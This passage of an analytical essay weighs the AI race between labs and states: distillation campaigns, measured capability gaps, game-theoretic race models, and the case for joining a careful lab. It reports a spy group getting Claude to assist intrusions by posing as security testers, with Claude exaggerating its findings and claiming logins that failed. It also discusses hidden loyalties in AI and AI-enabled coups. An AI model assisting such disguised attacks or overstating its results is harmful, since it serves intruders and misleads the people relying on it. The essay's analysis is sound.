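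In the most detailed public account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. ChinaTalk reports that a much larger campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September 2026, involved 151 million exchanges.

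These figures come from a company that wants stricter export controls and has an interest in explaining its competitors' progress this way. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique. Anthropic agrees that it can be legitimate, and says companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Toner, the American companies are alleging a contractual violation, a breach of their terms of service. Distilling a model doesn't make a company a hostile actor, but it may give a hostile state better models.

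IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which China's shortage of computing power should set it back. It based this estimate on little evidence, mainly experiments such as DeepSeek's with its R1 model. New defences may reduce the benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures, and ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see the code a model writes and many of the actions it takes.

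Distillation alone seems an unlikely way to reach AGI first, because the follower needs a stronger model to learn from. But it could bring a follower far enough to continue without one. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training.

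### A documented espionage campaign

A hostile actor can also get access to an AI model by opening an account. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group got Claude to help by making its requests look like legitimate security testing, and it broke into a small number of its targets.

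By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as exaggerating what it had found and claiming to have login details that didn't work. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025, closed the accounts and informed the organisations affected. Outsiders have had little evidence to check Anthropic's version of events.

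If the account is right, state-linked spies used an American model even though China had capable models of its own. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could monitor their activity and cut them off, which it couldn't have done if they had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

### What the measured gaps mean

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch used a lenient test for catching up, in which an open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the comparisons when Epoch repeatedly resampled the data. If the test had required a higher score outright, the gap would have been six months.

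AISI and CAISI instead look for an earlier model that performs about as well as the new one. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as capable on cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models and the frontier, general capability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
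| Epoch AI, long-run average | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

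The gap AISI measures in cyber capability has narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities, or assuming that open models will soon match the large jumps in cyber capability it saw in Mythos Preview (an Anthropic model) and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Epoch's October figure may partly reflect those jumps, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

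The true gaps may be larger. Epoch can only include models with enough public results, and American companies often wait months to release their best models. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

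Some sources report a much smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models have largely caught up with American models in quality. But the measured gap depends heavily on which tests are used, as CAISI's results for two models show.

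| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Developing attacks on software (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

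The models look almost equal in mathematics because both get nearly everything right. On the unpublished software test, Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high.

All the figures in months measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The second is the lead as defined earlier, and nobody can measure it directly. Suppose a follower scores 90 today, which the leader scored six months ago, and the leader now scores 100. If the follower gains 10 points a year, it needs another year to reach 100. If it gains 40, it needs three months. So a measured gap of six months is a reasonable estimate of the lead only if the follower keeps improving about as fast as the leader recently did.

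### Could the winner become the danger?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In their summary of the paper, they explain that even a dictator today needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. AI that surpasses top experts at tasks such as cyberattacks, weapons development and strategic planning could make their cooperation unnecessary.

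The paper identifies three ways this could become easier. An institution's leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that everyone else trusts. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

Alignment research doesn't remove this danger, and may make it worse. A system that reliably does what its developer intends will also help the developer carry out a coup. Being careful about accidents doesn't remove the danger either, because a company might delay a release for months to prevent loss of control while its chief executive gains sole command of the most capable AI in the world. Even if the founders are trustworthy, someone else may later run the company, or a government may take it over.

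The danger of a coup is part of r for whichever company wins. If it raises every company's r equally, the benefit of helping the careful developer win stays the same. The benefit shrinks only if a coup is more likely at the careful developer than at its rivals, because that narrows the gap between its r and theirs. A large lead could make a coup there more likely, because nobody outside the company would have comparable AI to resist with.

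Nobody has staged such a coup, so this argument rests on capabilities that AI may gain, not on past cases. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share frontier systems with several groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Sharing systems more widely may make it harder to defend against outsiders, since it gives more people a chance to steal or distil a model. A company could reduce this risk by letting outsiders use its models under supervision while keeping the weights secure.

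### How a leader helps its followers

Followers also benefit from a leader's work in ways other than distillation. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They can adopt methods already shown to work, and buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the original price. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that they can learn from gossip, from researchers who change employers, and by reconstructing the work from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible leads other companies to put effort into it.

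ChinaTalk estimates that China, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. This estimate relies heavily on IFP's uncertain figures, but it suggests American companies lose about half the lead they might otherwise have.

A careful company gains less protection from going faster if hostile states make progress by following it. Suppose, with invented dates, that the company would reach AGI in January 2030 and a hostile state would reach it seven months later, in August. The company then speeds up and gets there in July 2029. If the state makes all its progress independently, it still arrives in August 2030, and the lead grows to 13 months. If the state depends entirely on following the company, it arrives in February 2030, so the lead is still seven months and the state has AGI six months sooner. China is probably somewhere between these extremes. The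 more it depends on following, the more a careful company could gain from better security, from stopping distillation and from publishing less about how to build capable models.

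## How does competition change the care each developer takes?

A careful developer with a rival close behind has a reason to hurry, and hurrying usually leaves less time for precautions. In the invented example of total risk, fiercer competition added 0.05 to every developer's r, the chance that the developer causes a catastrophe if it reaches AGI first. Nobody has measured the real increase, but several formal models of the race show what it would depend on.

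### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a simple model that several later papers extend. In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

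A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The paper states how safe the leader will be without showing the algebra, which is short:

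1. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower's expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s.
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Its safety must be just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff.
3. So the follower cuts its precautions to win only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

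The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead Δ is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. The leader could also get stuck at a lower level of safety if the follower had already cut its own precautions too far. But if both teams start out safe and cut precautions a little at a time, which is one way Armstrong and colleagues imagine it happening, they stop at Δ/e.

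With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 0.8. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 0.6. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while keeping e at 1 would have the same effect.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but only the follower's e affects how careful the leader is. A leader that would be happy for its rival to win still has to cut precautions if the rival can't bear to lose. The leader can take more care if the follower trusts it. With a lead of 0.2 and a follower whose e is 0.25, for example, the leader's safety is 0.8. Someone who joins a company because they dread its rivals winning has a high e, and if their company is behind, that dread makes the leader less careful.

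Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering e, the enmity between teams, by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study another option, in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits so that losing the race is less bad for them.

To calculate average risks, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the range 0 to µ. A larger µ lets capabilities differ more, so winning depends more on capability and less on taking risks. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2, so capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

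| Chance of disaster (µ = 2) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every column, five teams are more dangerous than two. When everyone knows everyone's capability, this is because more teams make it more likely that the top two are close in capability. The one exception can occur when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

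### What moving researchers does to the gap

The paper's model is easy to apply to the question of where researchers should work, though the paper doesn't discuss it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two leading companies have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, that they know this, and that e = 1.

| Move | Leader | Closest rival | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
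| Researchers worth 0.1 leave the rival for the leader | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Researchers worth 0.1 join the leader from a university | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Researchers worth 0.1 join the rival from a university | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Researchers worth 0.1 leave the leader for the rival | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 100% |

Moving talent lowers the risk when it widens the leader's lead and raises the risk when it helps a rival catch up. If worried researchers kept joining the company at 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 80% to 100% as that company drew level with the leader, and would fall back to 80% only when it was 0.2 ahead. The researchers would have reduced the risk only if their company's lead was larger than that by the time somebody reached AGI.

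This application of the model leaves out the main reason for people to gather at a careful company. The model assumes every team is equally concerned about safety, so only the size of the gap matters, not which company leads. Someone who thinks the company at 0.8 is much more careful than the leader could accept every result in the table and still want to help that company overtake, if they thought its extra care would reduce the danger more than a closer race would increase it.

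The table also assumes that researchers only add capability. Alignment researchers might instead lower the safety tax, the time, computing power or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Suppose they halve it, so that the leader gives up only half a unit of speed for each unit of safety. With the original gap of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. The result is the same if the leader publishes the method and the follower uses it too. So in this version of the model, publishing safety research doesn't reduce safety, as long as the research doesn't also increase capability.

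### Splitting the industry into more companies

Part of the worry about founding a careful company is that it adds a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of competing firms affects each firm's choices. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

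Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources, which companies divide between speed and safety. Two companies with 50 units each might spend 60% of them on speed, while five companies with 20 units each might spend 75%. These invented figures illustrate how more competitors can mean less spending on safety. The total falls from 40 units to 25, even though the industry has the same resources overall.

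Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests why this happens. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises, which adds x × se/µ to its expected payoff. The cut does harm only if that team wins, so the expected loss is x/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). Doubling the number of teams halves each team's expected loss from cutting safety, and so halves the level of safety they choose.

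Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

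Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six equally matched companies are racing. Reaching AGI safely is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −50 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. Even the winner's expected payoff is negative: 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. But one company can't stop the race by leaving it. If it stays out, it expects −35, because it still faces the catastrophe. If it races, its one-in-six chance of winning adds 5 (0.3 × 100 ÷ 6), so it expects −30. All six would prefer that nobody raced, which would leave them at zero.

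The company would still take part even if taking part raised the chance of catastrophe from 70% to 72%, because its expected payoff would be about −31, compared with −35 if it stayed out. These figures include only the harm to the company itself. A company that also considered the harm to everyone else would give the two extra percentage points far more weight, and might well stay out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating the release of AGI as an investment that a developer can postpone. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers rush ahead despite expecting a loss.

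A new company usually brings new investment as well as taking a share of existing resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has enough to invest in safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many.

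Gathering safety researchers from several companies into one makes the industry more concentrated if that company already exists and some of the others shrink or merge, but more fragmented if the researchers found a new company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results favour concentration, at least if the remaining companies are no less careful.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which uses different assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion about extra competitors. The effect of going from five companies to six is therefore much less certain than that of going from one to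 two.

Polborn also finds that all the players choose the same level of unsafe activity, even if some value winning less than others do, and that only the most reckless player determines which levels can last.

### Could a cautious competitor make its rivals more careful?

Of these models, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' comes closest to supporting the case for a careful company. In their model, if one company convinces the others that it will invest more in safety, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A cautious public project can also help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government project designed to put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to take more care.

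Adding a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how this could work. With the original lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader instead commits to a safety level of 0.6, whatever its rival does, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 60%.

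The promise backfires if two followers each have a capability of 0.8. Once the leader is no longer a threat, they compete with each other, each cutting precautions to get ahead until neither takes any, and the chance of disaster rises to 100%. Alexander's worry about handing the lead to the companies just behind looks like this case. So a careful leader's promise helps most when the remaining rivals aren't in a close race with each other.

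A cautious project that is far behind would change nothing in this version of the model, because no other developer has to beat it. To have an effect, a public project would need enough chips and researchers to be a serious competitor, which is a lot. If it took them from private companies, those companies would have fewer of both for safety work.

Rivals must also believe the promise, which may be harder when a private company makes it. Investors expect the company to win customers, so its rivals have reason to doubt that it would let them get ahead. A government can more easily fund a project that doesn't need to come first, though it may face the same pressure if another country is racing.

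### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

In every row of the table of average risks, disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising. A team that knows its rival is just behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team without any information about capabilities chooses a level of safety that suits an average race.

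The result relies on an extreme assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace it with a contest in which luck also plays a part. For two states with scores A and B:

P(the first state wins) = e^(mA) / (e^(mA) + e^(mB))

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time if m = 1, 88% if m = 10, and almost always if m = 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model corresponds to an infinite m.

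In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear, but states that learn they are close together cut safety drastically to win. When decisiveness is high, the second effect is stronger, so the race is more dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Otherwise public information is safer. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous whatever the states know, because cutting safety is more likely to win the race.

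The race for the atomic bomb shows how uncertainty about a rival's progress can lead developers to take more risk. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller privately urged the US government to delay while the team did more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the work went ahead partly because of uncertainty about how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

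Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. If AGI comes from training larger versions of today's models, the race is probably quite decisive, and publishing every company's exact position could make a close race worse. If AGI needs a new idea, openness is more likely to help. Companies are already fairly open about their positions, publishing benchmark scores for most new models, but they may keep their best systems private for months.

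Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. This assumption is perhaps the most serious weakness of models with a single winner, because a company that comes second may build its own AGI a few months later, and that system could also cause a catastrophe. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because safety is then partly a shared good and each state can leave some of the effort to the other.

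A large lead may be less reassuring than Armstrong and colleagues' model implies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which the race unfolds over time. In that model, a larger gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity between them is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### An experiment on falling behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that is too far behind doesn't try to catch up by taking risks. Real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired up people online and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants.

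In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. It earned 2.4 units instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared them.

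The winner might then lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's choices and positions throughout.

The payoffs gave players a strong reason to be slightly less safe than their rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and expects about 99 units. But a player who chooses Unsafe in every round against a rival who always chooses Safe expects only about 12.

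The experiment confirmed neither of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't. They found other patterns only by looking for them afterwards, so those patterns need confirming in a new experiment.

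The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival's choices. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move the same player from a 50% chance to about 57%. This effect was barely significant when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimates suggest a slight effect in the opposite direction, with those further ahead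 more likely to choose Unsafe again.

If companies behave like these participants, one company's carelessness will spread to its rivals, and a careful company may be tempted to copy careless ones. But the participants were individuals playing for small prizes, without a company's board, reputation or regulators. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. In a race to AGI, a setback might hurt everyone, which could make developers more careful or, as in the example of the six companies, give them less reason to stay out of the race.

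### When does the market reward safety?

All of these models assume that safety work slows developers down. Critics can point to RLHF, which alignment researchers developed and which made language models much easier to sell. Aschenbrenner also argues that a company may be unable to deploy AGI without showing that it is safe. If customers or governments demand safety, taking precautions may help a company win.

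Customer demand for safety would make a large difference in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If customers value safety enough that the first 0.5 of it doesn't slow a company down, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.7 when e = 1. This is because the follower can't gain anything by dropping precautions its customers want. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%, although the race is as close as before.

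Whether the market works like this depends on whether buyers can judge a system's safety and whether they bear the harm when it fails. A business will soon notice if an AI system deletes its files or gives its customers false information, and can switch to another supplier. It can't easily tell whether a system has a 1% or a 5% chance of escaping human control, and most of the harm from an escape would fall on people who never bought the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace to its source. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

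Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a similar argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thought competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, even though customers, courts and regulators can all give them reasons to develop AI responsibly. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which each company would take more care if it could rely on the others to do the same.

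So the assumption that safety slows development is too pessimistic about everyday reliability but seems more reasonable for precautions against rare catastrophes, and those precautions matter most to the total risk. A company could respond to its customers by making its systems steadily more reliable while still cutting the tests that would reveal a danger nobody had seen before.

The models also simplify by having each developer choose its level of care only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that repeatedly decide whether to race or pause.

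Even a company with no rivals might take too much risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for the rewards, harm that falls on others, and competition between developers. Merging every frontier company into one would remove only the competition. A law that made developers pay for the harm they cause would reduce some of the remaining pressure, but after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect damages.

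Rules that bind every company could also help the companies, because each could take more care without falling behind the others. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be one reason some AI companies call for regulation while spending billions of dollars on the race.

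## What is the case for gathering in one careful company?

Most models of racing give reasons against adding another company, even a careful one. Anthropic's founders knew the danger and started the company anyway. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gives their reasons and admits that a company like theirs might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Parts of it are now out of date, since Anthropic was only starting to offer its model Claude to the public at the time.

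Anthropic said it didn't know how hard alignment would be, and planned for three cases. If alignment is easy, existing methods are already nearly good enough. If it is hard but possible, Anthropic would look for and share safe ways to train powerful systems. If it is close to impossible, Anthropic would gather proof of this and warn the world, so that it could stop developing dangerous AI. Anthropic said it should act as if the worst case might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise.

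A careful frontier company might help by giving safety researchers the strongest models to study, reaching AGI before its rivals, setting an example that those rivals copy, and getting governments to listen.

### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic says a major reason it exists is that safety research needs frontier models. Some of the failures it worries about most might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some methods also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by judging answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that proving it would require working on large models.

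Paying to use another company's models isn't enough, according to a footnote. Researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need to work at the company that builds it. They may also see failures that outsiders would miss. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's alignment team published a report, listed on the company's *Alignment* page, on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use.

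This is a good argument for working at some frontier company, but it doesn't show that everyone should work at the same one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have strong models to study too.

The argument is also weaker than it was in 2023. Outsiders can retrain open-weight models and study their internals, and these models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Some outsiders can also study closed models. According to Globaia, METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models. But METR needed Anthropic's permission, and a company can refuse a critic more easily than it can keep its own staff from seeing what its models do.

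### How much of the research still needs people?

If AI can do much of the research, gathering more people in one place is less valuable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which the company gave nine copies of Claude an open-ended safety problem. The copies proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. Two human researchers worked on the problem for a week.

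Anthropic measured how much of a performance gap AI agents and people each closed. The agents closed 97% of it and the people 23%. With invented scores of 60 for the starting point and 80 for the target, the agents would have reached 79.4 and the people 64.6.

But the agents worked for more than 800 hours in total, while two people working ordinary weeks would have put in about 80. The comparison doesn't show what the people would have achieved in 800 hours, or with agents to help them. It also covers a single problem, chosen by Anthropic, on which progress could be scored. Many of the hardest questions in alignment, such as whether a system is only pretending to behave well, have no such score.

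The agents' computing power cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. A small non-profit could afford that, provided the company sold it access to a good enough model. If agents do as well on other problems, people will be most useful for choosing what to study and judging whether the results are right. An extra researcher who mainly runs experiments would then add less, and the amount of computing power a company is willing to devote to safety would matter more.

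### Six per cent for safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was about 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

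These figures have several limits:

- They cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A large training run that started or finished that week could have changed them a lot.
- Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so it calls the figures conservative.
- Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise.
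- Anthropic did the counting itself. It plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures.

The boundary is also hard to draw. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition that regulators or companies could use to limit capabilities research. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify everything correctly, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. A company that wanted to look careful would have an incentive to do the opposite and classify capabilities research as harmless.

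Six per cent looks low beside some earlier proposals. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. But OpenAI's figure covers only computing power, while research budgets also include salaries. Safety research may also not speed up in proportion to the computing power it gets. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% makes safety researchers learn only about a fifth faster, because he assumes that half of what they learn needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns.

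Anthropic's publications give another rough indication. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, an online post, used a language model to classify AI companies' research by title, and found that the share of Anthropic's publications about safety had clearly fallen. The post concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, but allowed that the amount of safety research may not have fallen, since the people who build products may just be publishing more.

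Even if the true share is two or three times as high, most of Anthropic's research computing power goes to making its models more capable. Someone who joins to do safety research therefore also helps a company that does a great deal of other work. Whether that work lowers the risk depends mainly on whether the argument about reaching AGI first is right.

### A chance of arriving first

Anthropic has called its strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have companies focused on safety at the frontier than leave it to others. kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, scornfully quoted that passage and replied that the real risk was the rich and powerful keeping the technology for themselves. The bet does assume that the people running the careful company will use AGI well.

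A company can also be at the frontier without being ahead. If it is level with its rivals, it can study strong models and advise governments, but it has no lead time to use for precautions. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of about 154 on its index of overall capability. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 167, so Anthropic was not in front on that measure.

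A company could be several months ahead without the index showing it clearly. The uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, almost seven points. The two models are 13 points and about ten months apart, so seven points is about five months of progress.

A lead may become more valuable as AI speeds up AI research. According to Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. At twice the pace, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to. That would increase both the benefit of having a careful company in front and the danger of having a careless one there.

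Critics doubt that a company can pursue this lead and stay careful. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. In 2023 it said that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress elsewhere. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it said advanced the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

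Anthropic may never have made a firm promise. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online discussion of a later model, had asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said it had no such policy, and that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. So the decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is evidence of what Anthropic was willing to do when it was small and had no customers to lose, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with AGI.

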